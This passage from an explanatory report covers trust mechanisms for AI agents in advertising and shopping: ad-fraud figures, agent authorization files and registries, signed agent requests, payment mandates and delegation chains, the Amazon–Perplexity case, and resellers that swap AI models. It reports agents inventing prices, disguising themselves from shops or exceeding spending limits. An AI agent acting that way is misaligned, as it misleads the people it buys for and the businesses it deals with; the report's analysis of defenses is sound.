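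This matters for the statistics that PPC Land collected. IAB Europe's research found that global rates of invalid traffic doubled between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. DoubleVerify reported 140 percent more TV fraud schemes and variants in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. DoubleVerify's figure also depends on when it counts a changed bot as a new variant, and a company that hires more investigators will probably find more schemes and variants.

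The estimates also differ widely. The IAB Europe research put losses at 15 to 25 percent of global ad spending, whereas ANA's American benchmark found invalid traffic in only 0.1 percent of spending in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures cover different markets, and ANA's comes from unusually careful buyers. DoubleVerify's 9 percent figure applies only to campaigns that don't filter traffic before bidding, and advertisers that skip this protection may be careless in other ways. DoubleVerify also sells the protection, so a high number helps its business.

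Counting bid requests avoids some of these problems but is a poor guide to how much a scheme earns. At Methbot's rate of one sale for every 28 requests and $3.50 per thousand ads, BADBOX's 40 billion requests would bring in $5 million a day. If only one request in a thousand led to a sale, the income would be $140,000 a day. Device counts are no better. DoubleVerify estimated that ShadowBot, a 2025 scheme with more than 35 million fake mobile devices, cost unprotected advertisers $2.5 million, or about 7 cents per device.

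HUMAN attributed more than a million devices to the BADBOX 2.0 botnet, and a few months later Google attributed more than 10 million. The botnet may have grown, but the two companies may also have counted different things. According to the court order, the malware group's botnet included only a subset of the infected devices.

The criminal cases against Methbot and 3ve revealed how much the operators earned, but the BADBOX 2.0 order gives only one figure for Google's loss, "in excess of $5,000" in a year. That figure is the minimum loss required for this kind of claim under US computer fraud law and doesn't estimate how much the operators took.

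## Agents that buy and sell ads: registries and authorization files

Most of the frauds described so far took money from automated auctions. The ad industry is now building another way to buy ads, in which the advertiser's AI agent and the publisher's AI agent agree on a whole campaign before any ad runs. The Ad Context Protocol, or AdCP, provides common messages for these negotiations. Six companies, including Yahoo, PubMatic and the ad technology company Scope3, launched it in October 2025. A new trade association, AgenticAdvertising.org, governs it and gives brands, agencies, publishers and technology companies equal voting weight, according to AdCP's code repository.

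The IAB Tech Lab, which created ads.txt, has a competing program called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). Both have to deal with the problem that ads.txt addressed in 2017, which is how a buyer can tell whether a seller has permission to sell.

### Booking a campaign through two agents

Suppose the shoe company gives its agent $20,000 to spend on video ads in the United States and Canada. The agent must first find sellers. Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)* explains that the agent can search AgenticAdvertising.org's registry and read adagents.json, a file in which a publisher lists its sites and apps and the agents that may sell ads on them. The newspaper's file lists an agent that belongs to a supply-side platform.

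*Buy-Side Integration*, a guide from Prebid, the open-source project that maintains reference software for AdCP sellers, lists the next steps. The shoe company's agent asks what the sales agent supports, describes the campaign, and receives a list of "products", or packages of ad space. It also checks which video formats the newspaper accepts.

Say the sales agent proposes a million views of the newspaper's homepage video slot at $20 per thousand. In version 3.1 of the protocol, a proposal can start as a draft, which the buyer can ask to change. When the sales agent finalizes it, the seller commits to the price and terms and holds the space until a deadline. According to AdCP's *Release notes*, the buyer accepts by placing an order with the proposal's ID before that deadline. Prebid says a person at the newspaper may review the order before the sales agent passes it to the ad server, the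 software that chooses an ad for each slot. While the campaign runs, the shoe company's agent asks the sales agent for delivery reports.

In an auction, the shoe company would risk two cents on each of these views and have milliseconds to check each one. Its agent has more time to check, but it risks the whole $20,000 on a single decision.

The newspaper needs to know whether the agent works for the shoe company. A brand can publish a brand.json file with its agents' addresses and the keys for checking their signatures. Version 3.1 lets the brand limit an outside operator's authority by time and scope. The file can also name the agency that manages a brand, but the rules forbid others to treat that entry as proof of authority, because the agency has not confirmed it. For links between a parent company and its brands, AdCP borrowed the method of ads.txt and sellers.json, in which each side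 must name the other.

### What adagents.json adds to ads.txt

An adagents.json entry identifies an agent by its web address and can attach conditions to the permission, whereas an ads.txt line names an account at an exchange. The table combines descriptions from PPC Land and from *adagents.json* (2026), a guide for publishers by the ad company Sulvo.

| Field | What the publisher can state |
|---|---|
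| delegation_type | Whether the agent is a direct path to the publisher, sells on the publisher's behalf, or sells the space as part of an ad network's package |
| placement_ids, placement_tags | Which ad slots, or groups of slots, the agent may sell |
| countries | Where the permission applies |
| effective_from, effective_until | When the permission starts and ends |
| exclusive | Whether this agent is the only authorized path or one of several |
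| signing_keys | Which public keys a buyer should use to check the agent's signed answers |

The publisher names the slots, so a buyer doesn't have to work out what each ad platform calls them. The signing keys use the same principle as ads.cert but protect an agent's answers.

Suppose the newspaper wants the platform's agent to be the only seller of its homepage video slot, in the United States and Canada, for the first quarter of 2027. The entry could look like this:

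```
{
  "url": "https://agent.ssp.example",
  "authorized_for": "Homepage video, first quarter of 2027",
  "authorization_type": "property_ids",
  "property_ids": ["newspaper_site"],
  "placement_ids": ["hero_video"],
  "delegation_type": "delegated",
  "countries": ["US", "CA"],
  "effective_from": "2027-01-01T00:00:00Z",
  "effective_until": "2027-03-31T23:59:59Z",
  "exclusive": true
}
```

The nearest equivalent in ads.txt is one line:

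```
ssp.example, 101, RESELLER
```

If the platform offers a banner ad to readers in France in June, the offer passes the ads.txt check. A buyer that reads the longer entry can reject the offer because the slot, country and date don't match the entry. If a second agent offers the homepage video in February, the buyer can see that the newspaper promised that slot to someone else.

The *Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide* (2022) includes a country-specific case for publishers that have another company manage their ad sales, but this does not let the newspaper limit account 101 to one slot for three months.

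### A false claim that still passes

Suppose the platform's agent sells the shoe company a million homepage video views by people in the United States, but half of the views come from bots on infected home computers in Ohio. The agent's address, the slot, the country and the dates all match the newspaper's file, and the agent's signature is valid. The shoe company still loses $10,000. The "countries" field limits what the agent may sell, but it doesn't show where a visitor is or whether the visitor is a person.

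Slot names have a similar weakness. A publisher could name a tiny player at the bottom of the page "hero_video", and every offer of that slot would match the file. The owner of a copycat site such as nbcsportz.com could also publish a valid adagents.json file for its own domain.

### Who checks the extra fields

The added detail protects a buyer only if the buyer's software checks it. AdCP's official code library includes a function that looks for an agent's address in a publisher's file and can check whether the agent may sell ads on a particular site or app. In a May 2026 copy, this function did not check the ad slot, country, dates or signing keys.

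The function could also miss a limit on which sites an agent may sell. It looked for a list called "properties" inside the agent's entry, and treated a missing list as permission to sell everything the publisher owns. The newspaper's entry above has "property_ids" instead, as do the sample files that PPC Land and Sulvo printed. If the newspaper also owned a sports site, the function would have approved the platform's agent for that site too. This was one function in one version, and a buyer can write a stricter check, but a publisher that limits an agent's permission can't be sure that buyers will notice the limit.

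AdCP is stricter than ads.txt about missing files. Sulvo says buyer agents following AdCP will skip ad space that no publisher has declared, so a seller can't avoid the check by having no file.

Some enforcement has come from the platforms. In August 2026 PubMatic introduced checks that block AI agents from buying unapproved ad space, according to PPC Land's *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*. The checks apply to AdCP purchases on PubMatic's platform and don't depend on the buyer's agent following the rules.

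### The Tech Lab's registry

The Tech Lab's AAMP program includes software for buyer and seller agents, rules for running agents inside ad systems, and a public registry of agents. MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab's Katsur 'Clears The Air' On Agentic Mission* calls the registry the program's "trust layer."

To list an agent in the registry, a company submits the agent's name and web address, along with its own domain (PPC Land, 2026). The company proves that it controls the domain by adding a code from the registry to the domain's public records. The registry also matches the company with its ID in the industry's privacy programs and tests whether the agent's address responds.

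The registry had 10 entries on March 11, 2026. Amazon, PubMatic and Equativ had one each, the analytics company Burt Intelligence had two, and one entry was for the registry itself. None of the 10 belonged to a company listed as a demand-side platform. PPC Land was still citing this count in August, so the current number may be higher.

It is unclear how strictly the Tech Lab checked privacy IDs. PPC Land reported that a company's domain, legal identity and privacy ID must all match before the registry approves an entry. But the ID was an optional field, and PubMatic's entry was the only one that showed it.

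Even strict checks of this kind would mainly establish who runs an agent. A buyer would still need the newspaper's file to learn whether that agent may sell the newspaper's ads, and neither the checks nor the file would show whether the agent is honest. Adzos, the front company in the 3ve case, could probably have passed the domain and address checks.

### Agents that invent prices

Agents can also cause losses without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose the shoe company's agent has no recent prices for homepage video and makes up a going rate of $20 per thousand views, when similar slots sell for $14. On a million views, the company would overpay by $6,000. The Tech Lab found that earlier versions of its agents could invent prices, which look exactly like real ones.

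AAMP 2.3, which the Tech Lab released in July 2026, added a field that records where each price in a negotiation came from. PPC Land reports that a company can use it to stop its agent from making up a price when data is missing. The field cannot show that a price is fair. If a seller quotes $20 for a slot that normally costs $14, the field will correctly record the seller as the source.

The same release lets a buyer's agent check sellers and other vendors against a list of approved companies. The agent filters out unapproved vendors before considering them, then checks again just before completing a purchase. This could stop an agent from dealing with an unknown reseller, but the check is off by default. Companies whose staff already worry about their suppliers are the most likely to turn it on.

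### Extend the old files or replace them?

In March 2026, Brian O'Kelley, the chief executive of Scope3, argued for replacing ads.txt. His best example was streaming television, where a publisher may sell one slot itself, let a platform sell another, and license a third only in certain countries for a limited time. In ads.txt, these three different permissions can appear as identical RESELLER lines. A buyer that wants to shorten its supply chain might then cut off a path to good ad space and keep a path to bad space.

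O'Kelley also argued that patching an old standard can make it "technically richer while becoming harder to interpret." His own format, adagents.json, faces the same risk. By version 3.1, it could also describe audience data, including how a company modeled the data and which consent rules apply.

Neal Richter, who co-wrote the ads.txt specification and now works at Amazon, replied that its designers had considered O'Kelley's questions about which slots and countries a permission covers. He defended the original design but was willing to discuss fixing, extending or replacing it. Publishers made mistakes even in the simple ads.txt format. A format with several times as many fields gives them more chances to make errors, and permissions with end dates need regular attention.

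Existing buying systems already use the old files. Google's buying platform checks every seller and intermediary in the SupplyChain object and treats an empty object as unauthorized. Sulvo tells publishers to keep ads.txt because mistakes in it still cost them sales, and says adding adagents.json will not make Google or traditional buying platforms pay more.

Publishers that maintain both files will have to keep them consistent. If the newspaper stops working with the platform and removes it from ads.txt but not from the other file, auction buyers will refuse the platform's offers while AI agents continue to accept them. Publishers could avoid this by generating both files from a single record of their contracts.

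O'Kelley is right that ads.txt can't express many ordinary deals. But Google backed ads.txt, and adagents.json does not yet have a sponsor with that much influence. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and The Trade Desk were not among AdCP's founding members.

### Two standards for much the same job

In August 2026 Shailley Singh, the Tech Lab's chief operating officer, said that large parts of AdCP and AAMP are substitutes for each other, though the two are not complete substitutes. He listed 13 functions that both cover, including finding sellers, negotiating prices, getting human approval and identifying agents. He rejected the idea of using AdCP to plan and book campaigns and AAMP to deal with individual ads as they appeared, which some people in the industry had hoped would let them avoid choosing between the two.

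AAMP builds on OpenRTB, the existing standard for bid requests, so ad platforms can reuse much of their software. AdCP instead describes what a purchase should accomplish and leaves more of the execution to each platform. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the ad company Adform, also sees little difference in what the two protocols do.

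Schlosser estimated that custom-built deal connections to supply-side platforms take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard. If each standard took 50 days, supporting both would take 100 days, still far less than custom work. Schlosser expects ad platforms to translate between the two standards so that advertisers don't have to choose. Adform would be one of those platforms and would have to pay for the engineering.

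Translating between standards could weaken the checks, though. If one standard cannot express a condition such as exclusivity, the translation may drop it, and the buyer would have to trust the intermediary platform to report it.

### What was running in late 2026

Hardly any advertising money was passing through either protocol in September 2026, according to Schlosser. *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026), a July opinion column in MediaPost, said that companies were adopting agents but that the debate over standards had slowed them.

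Some systems were in use. VIOOH, which sells digital billboard space, automated more than 100 requests for packages of ad space in the first half of 2026. Those requests may not all have led to sales, and the figure does not show how much anyone spent. Dappier's *Sales Agent MCP* describes an AdCP sales agent that buyers' agents can connect to. It offers a single product, sponsored questions in publishers' AI chat windows, and the document gives no sales figures.

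In August, the social media company X began letting outside AI agents work directly in its advertising accounts. The agents connect to one company's system, not to a market of competing sellers. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, reports that ten of the 23 tools can change live accounts, but every campaign an agent creates stays paused until a person activates it. That person can catch a wrong budget or an absurd price, but can't tell any better than the agent whether future viewers will be human.

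In September the Tech Lab proposed AAMP 3.0, which would standardize how buyers request offers and how sellers answer them. The Tech Lab accepted public comments on the proposal until October 22, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes RFP-To-Buy Process For Agentic Ads, Seeks Comment* (2026).

Britain's data protection regulator was also still gathering information. It gave companies that deploy AI agents, including ad technology companies, until November 20 to answer 30 questions. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, says the topics include agent IDs and logs that would reveal tampering. Neither adagents.json nor a registry entry records what an agent agreed to buy, so such logs could help settle a dispute about it.

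Fraudsters have had little reason to attack these systems because so little money is at stake. A low rate of fraud in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the new files and registries will work well when agents control larger budgets.

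## Shopping agents: signatures and the passing on of authority

AI agents have bought few ads so far, but they already shop for consumers. A shop visited by an agent needs to know whether it has dealt with that agent before, whom the agent is buying for and how much the agent may spend. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing automated web requests, helps only with the first of these. Payment protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Google address the other two.

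### How a shop recognizes a signed agent

Automated visitors to websites usually identify themselves by a line of text that names their software or by their internet address. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that anyone can copy the text and that it is often unclear who is using an address rented from a cloud company. They propose digital signatures instead, as the designers of ads.cert did for bid requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, and Major works at Google.

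Take a company that runs shopping agents from the domain agents.example. One of its agents visits shoes.example:

1. Before any visit, the company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a standard address on agents.example.
2. The agent asks the shop for a page. Its request contains the directory's address and a signature calculated with the private key. The signature covers at least the shop's domain, the directory's address, and the signature's own creation and expiry times.
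3. The shop fetches the public key from the directory and saves a copy for later visits.
4. The shop checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the shop applies its own rules for agents.example, such as a limit on how many pages its agents may load.

The shop can also leave the checking to a company that filters its traffic.

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major acknowledge that it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again at a new one. The protocol is for honest operators who want shops to recognize them on the next visit.

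That may be enough for reading a page, but not for making a purchase. A signature that covers only the shop's domain works for any request to that shop until it expires, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. An attacker who captured a request to look at shoes could attach its signature to an order. The operator can prevent this by also signing the exact page and the contents of the order, but the draft does not require it.

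Stolen keys are another weakness. The operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but shops will keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies of the directory. In the draft's sample directory, those copies last a day.

Web Bot Auth is still an internet draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, can change or abandon. The working group was due to finish its specifications by April 30, 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog's guide to the protocol. But Meunier and Major's draft was still with the group on September 1, and it expires on March 5, 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard card for describing a signer and a format for lists of signers.

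The main draft accommodates software that uses an earlier format, which shows that some operators already sign their requests. But Meunier and Major note that most web requests have no signature.

### Consent, spending limits and receipts

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. According to Visa, the agent uses a signed message to inform the shop that it wants to look up or buy a specific product, and whether the customer already has an account or has dealt with the shop before. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that the agent can also include payment details and that the initial specifications apply only to Visa's network.

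The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* say this check shows that the agent comes from "a trustworthy source," but a signature can show this only if Visa has already decided which agents to trust. The assurance is therefore only as good as Visa's vetting. Ad exchanges also vetted their sellers, and 3ve still sold through more than 60,000 accounts.

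An agent's message that it intends to buy something also does not show that the customer agreed. Visa has a related service for this, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in which the customer approves purchase instructions and the agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number. Visa says the service also includes controls on its payment network. These could stop an excessive payment even if the agent and the shop both ignored the customer's instructions.

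Mastercard and American Express are working with Cloudflare on using Web Bot Auth to authenticate agents, according to Digital Transactions. This would help a shop recognize the agent but would not show what the cardholder approved. A spending limit, such as the $400 budget the granola maker gave her agent, has to come from somewhere else.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, turns the customer's approval into a signed record called a mandate. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that AP2 ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If a customer approves shoes for $80 and the shop charges $180, the altered order's hash will not match the one in her mandate. She can use the mismatch and her signed receipt to dispute the charge.

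AP2 also ties the mandate to a key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the key. But an agent could still present one mandate twice. Suppose a customer sets a total limit of $400, and her agent sends a $300 order to each of two shops at the same time. Each order is under the limit, and both shops check it before either payment goes through, so the customer ends up spending $600.

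*Provable Authority* proposes to prevent this by reserving the money first. The first order reserves $300 and receives a credential that works once. Only $100 remains, so the second order fails. Lan and colleagues have proposed single-use enforcement for AP2 itself.

AP2 is only at version 0.2, and there is little evidence of how much anyone uses these protocols. Nuvei and other payment processors support Visa's protocol, but a list of partners shows which companies plan to support a protocol, not how many purchases go through it.

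### Three agents buy one photograph

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, and AP2 does not yet specify how one agent can pass its authority to another. Both gaps matter as soon as an agent hires another agent to help with a task.

Suppose the granola maker's agent hires an image agent for her campaign. The image agent hires a search agent that specializes in photo archives, and the search agent finds a suitable photograph at photos.example. Each agent should receive only the authority it needs for its part of the job:

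| Who signs | Who receives the authority | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| The granola maker | Her agent | Campaign costs of up to $400 this month |
| Her agent | The image agent | Image licenses for the campaign, up to $60 this week |
| The image agent | The search agent | One license from photos.example, up to $25 today |
| The search agent | No one; it places the order | A license for photograph 7731 at $22 |

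Each permission names the public key of the agent that receives it. Photos.example can therefore check that the key named in one row made the signature in the next, all the way from the granola maker to the order. It can also check that no permission allows more than the one before it. If the image agent had allowed the search agent to spend $100, the shop would see that the image agent was itself allowed to spend only $60.

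This narrowing does not require every agent to contact the granola maker's payment provider. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what groups of agents may do, uses credentials called macaroons. Anyone holding a macaroon can add a restriction to it but can't take one away. The provider starts with a secret key k and calculates a code for the original permission. Each later code depends on the previous one:

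t₀ = H(k, "campaign costs up to $400")

t₁ = H(t₀, "image licenses up to $60")

t₂ = H(t₁, "one photograph up to $25")

Nobody can run the calculation H backwards. The image agent receives t₁ but not t₀, so it can add the $25 limit but can't remove the $60 limit. The search agent receives only t₂. When it presents t₂ and the three restrictions, the provider uses k to repeat the calculation and checks whether the result matches t₂.

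But photos.example doesn't have k, so it has to ask the provider to do the check. The provider could also have produced every code itself, so the codes are weak evidence in a dispute with the provider. Meunier and Major prohibit shared secrets in Web Bot Auth partly for this reason. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also discusses Biscuits, similar credentials that use public keys, so a shop can check them without knowing a secret.

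*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect such a chain to a real person or company. It would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to let people sign in with an account from another company. OpenID Connect already has a token that carries information about the user, and the proposal would add credentials for the agent. It would also translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that a person can audit, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

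In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three tools. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links it to an agent or to something the agent did. Certification provides assurance about the agent's behavior. An agent ID holds this and other information. Photos.example could use identity binding to learn that the granola company stands behind the order, even though it has dealt only with the search agent. Chan and colleagues also want ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions, which would help if the search agent bought the wrong license.

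Several groups are trying to turn such ideas into standards. *AIP* (2026) proposes a chain of tokens that combines identity, narrowed permissions and a record of each step. It cites several internet drafts from 2026, including an agent authorization profile for OAuth 2.0 and transaction tokens for agents. Shops have no obligation to follow these drafts.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals share four principles: keep the whole chain of delegation, narrow the authority at each step, tie it to one task, and leave evidence for an audit. It warns that this is a "shared design intuition" among a few early sources, not a consensus. *AI Identity* (April 2026) concluded that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegation. For now, photos.example would probably have to rely on a contract with one of the agents' operators.

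### What a perfect chain can miss

Even if every signature in the chain is valid, one of the agents may have granted the wrong permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI model may have to decide how much authority a task requires, while cryptography only stops later agents from expanding that authority. If the granola maker's agent misjudged the job and gave the image agent $300, photos.example would see nothing wrong.

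Limiting each permission also doesn't limit the total spent. The granola maker's agent could hire seven image agents and give each of them $60. Every permission would be well under $400, but together the agents could spend $420. A shop that sees only one of the seven chains can't detect this, but the payment provider can if all the payments pass through it and it keeps a running total.

An order can comply with every limit and still be unrelated to what the granola maker wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how an action can be authenticated but detached from the purpose of the original permission. For example, the search agent could license a photograph of a tractor for $22, and the order would pass every signature and limit check.

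Showing the shop the whole chain also has a drawback. If photos.example can see that the search agent may spend $25, it has a reason to charge $25 for a photograph it would otherwise sell for $22. It would be better to send the spending limits only to the payment provider and show the shop what the agent may buy. AP2 already divides the checks this way.

### Many customers behind one signature

A company that runs agents for 100,000 customers could sign all their requests with one key. Meunier and Major favor keys that represent a company or a role over keys tied to a person, because a personal key would make that person easy to track. But a shared key re-creates the problem of pooled ad accounts, where a buyer could identify the account but not who was using it.

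Suppose 500 of the 100,000 customers use their agents to claim refunds for goods they did receive. A shop that can check only the signature sees one operator with a fraud rate of half a percent. Blocking the operator would turn away 99,500 honest customers, while accepting it would let the other 500 keep cheating. The cheats benefit from the honest customers' good record, just as the low-quality site benefited from the sports site's seller ID.

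An operator could also share its identity on purpose. For a fee, it could sign requests from another company's agents without examining them. The shop would see a valid signature from an operator it trusted and give that operator's privileges to agents it would otherwise have refused. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to tell apart, but an operator that profits from mixing them would have no reason to do this.

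The comparison with ad accounts is weaker once a customer pays. The owner of a pooled ad account collects the money for every site in the pool, whereas a shopper often pays with her own card and has the goods sent to her own address. The shop can use these details to distinguish her from the operator's other customers. It has less information to identify her when agents only compare prices or reserve scarce tickets, or when the operator pays for everything from its own account.

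Operators could attach a code for each customer to their signed requests, so that a shop could block one code without blocking the rest or knowing the customers' names. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorized parties might see identity information, for example for legal action, or that an agent might reveal only that a real person is responsible for it. Visa's data about a customer's earlier dealings with a shop could serve a similar purpose.

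These solutions still depend on the operator, because if it gives a customer a new code whenever she asks, she can escape a bad record as easily as an operator that moves to a new address. The problem gets worse when authority passes through more agents. If the search agent signed only with its own company's key, photos.example could not tell whether the client was the granola maker or somebody it had already banned.

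### Agents that arrive unsigned

Signing a request is optional, and Meunier and Major warn that a shop can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an ordinary bot or an AI agent. The shop can ask for a signature, but a person using an ordinary browser can't provide one.

Any honest publisher could post an ads.txt file, so Google could eventually refuse to buy from websites that didn't have one. But a shop can't refuse all unsigned visitors without losing its human customers. To enforce a rule that agents must sign, it needs another way to recognize agents that don't.

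Existing bot-detection tools may miss most disguised AI agents. On October 29, 2026, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, announced that six widely used tools had caught only 3.1 to 14.8 percent of such agents in its tests. It claimed that its own new product, RAD-S1, had caught at least 98.8 percent. RAD-S1 classifies visitors mainly by how they behave on a site rather than by how they identify themselves.

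Resemble AI was testing its competitors and left out information needed to judge the results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company named the six tools but did not give a sample size or list the agents it tested. It also did not say how often RAD-S1 mistakes people for agents, which matters because a tool that labeled every visitor an agent would catch every agent.

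As with ad-bot detectors, even a low error rate could mean that many of the flagged visitors are people. A shop might accept that if it only asked flagged visitors to complete an extra check, but not if it turned them away. The six competing tools might have missed so many agents because their makers set them to avoid flagging people.

Another vendor's comparison, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, used a more clearly defined task. Automated visitors had to fill in a product review form before the detection tools judged them. The test used equal numbers of simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents, so a shop with a different mix could get a very different overall detection rate from the same tool.

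Independent tests would be more useful if other people could repeat them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), an academic study of how to attribute web agents, makes its test site and logging system public. A shop or a rival research group could use these to test a vendor's claims on agents it chooses itself.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to try to make shopping agents identify themselves. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can shop for a user. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently in Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later, alleging that Perplexity was committing computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*,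 2025).

In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold about a week later and threw it out on August 4.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges understood that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but do not contact Amazon's servers.

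The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its hacking claim, and its claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

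The decision is narrow. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, so a case about an agent that visits shops directly from its maker's servers could end differently. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

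Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court on August 18, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on September 10. This is the latest ruling in the dispute, and the case returned to the lower court.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves this, the factual basis for the August ruling could weaken. The new complaint relies on contract law, which the ruling left open.

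Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse couldn't see people's passwords or payment methods. Before the block, Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon's objections are partly about security, but the company also has a commercial interest. It complained that agents bypass the personalized features of its shopping pages. Amazon's spokesperson said shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

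This reduces an honest operator's incentive to sign. A publisher that posted an ads.txt file could expect buyers to reject counterfeits and buy more of its real ad space, but an agent that identifies itself to a shop may make itself easier to block. Shops that want agents to sign will probably have to offer something in return, such as faster access or fewer interruptions.

### Large operators and privacy

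Critics can object that signatures will favor large companies. A shop that knows only a few big operators may accept their agents and refuse everyone else's. A new operator could then struggle to build a reputation, because shops would turn its agents away before it could earn one.

Meunier and Major designed the protocol to avoid some of this. Any operator can publish a key on its own website and needs no prior relationship with the shops its agents visit. Signing may even help small operators, because the existing alternative, buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, is expensive and requires specialist knowledge.

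This answers the objection to the signatures but not the objection to the lists of trusted signers that shops may use with them. Few shops will research thousands of unfamiliar operators, so most will probably rely on companies such as Cloudflare and Visa to do it. Cloudflare helped write the main Web Bot Auth draft, filters traffic for shops and works with the card networks. Amazon, which blocks agents it has not approved, employs a co-author of the registry draft. Small operators would be better protected if shops could choose among several lists, with published criteria and a way to appeal a rejection.

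Signing can also reduce privacy. The identity behind a signing key is public, so a shop can connect all the requests made with that key. If the key belongs to one person, shops could combine their records and reconstruct much of what she looked at and bought. Meunier and Major respond that operators should not tie keys to individuals and should change them regularly, and that an agent that needs to stay anonymous should not use the protocol.

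A key shared by 100,000 customers protects their privacy well, but it also protects the 500 who cheat. As a compromise, the operator could give each customer a different code at each shop. Shoes.example could then recognize a returning customer and block her if she cheated. If it compared records with another shop, the codes would not reveal that both had served the same person, although her card number or delivery address still might.

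## Resold AI models: whether buyers get the model they paid for

A shop can learn from a signature which company runs an agent, but not which AI model the agent runs on. The company itself may not know, because many developers reach models through an intermediary that forwards each request to a model and returns the answer. A dishonest intermediary can send the request to a cheap model and return the answer under a better model's name.

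### Who resells access to models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. They charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Routers, also called gateways or relays, offer several companies' models through one account. Some, such as OpenRouter, disclose where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a service that does not document where requests go, sells access through its own accounts, and gets around a model maker's regional restrictions. OpenAI, for example, does not allow direct access from China, Russia or Iran.

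Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Resellers also attract customers with low prices. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese grey market that sells access to Anthropic's Claude models at up to 90 percent off. Such discounts don't prove that the model is fake, because a reseller that gets the real model for almost nothing has little reason to replace it. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, explains that resellers get cheap access by abusing free trials, routing requests through companies' unprotected support bots, and sometimes using stolen credit cards. Okta, an identity-security company, examined a reseller called Poison Claude, which attributed its low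 prices to "bonus credits" from accounts it had bought.

A reseller that pays the full price has more reason. Suppose the real model costs it $10 per million tokens, a cheaper model costs $1, and it charges customers $8. If it replaces a share ρ of the answers, its profit per million tokens is

8 − 10(1 − ρ) − 1ρ = 9ρ − 2

An honest reseller loses $2, one that replaces a quarter of the answers makes 25 cents, and one that replaces all of them makes $7. Replacing only some answers is less profitable but harder to detect, so *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposed detection method, concentrates on that case.

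### How this compares with domain spoofing

A dishonest reseller puts a false model name in its response, just as a domain spoofer puts a false website name in a bid request. The customer pays for quality it does not receive, and the maker of the named model loses a sale and may be blamed for bad answers. A researcher who publishes results from the wrong model also misleads anyone who relies on those results.

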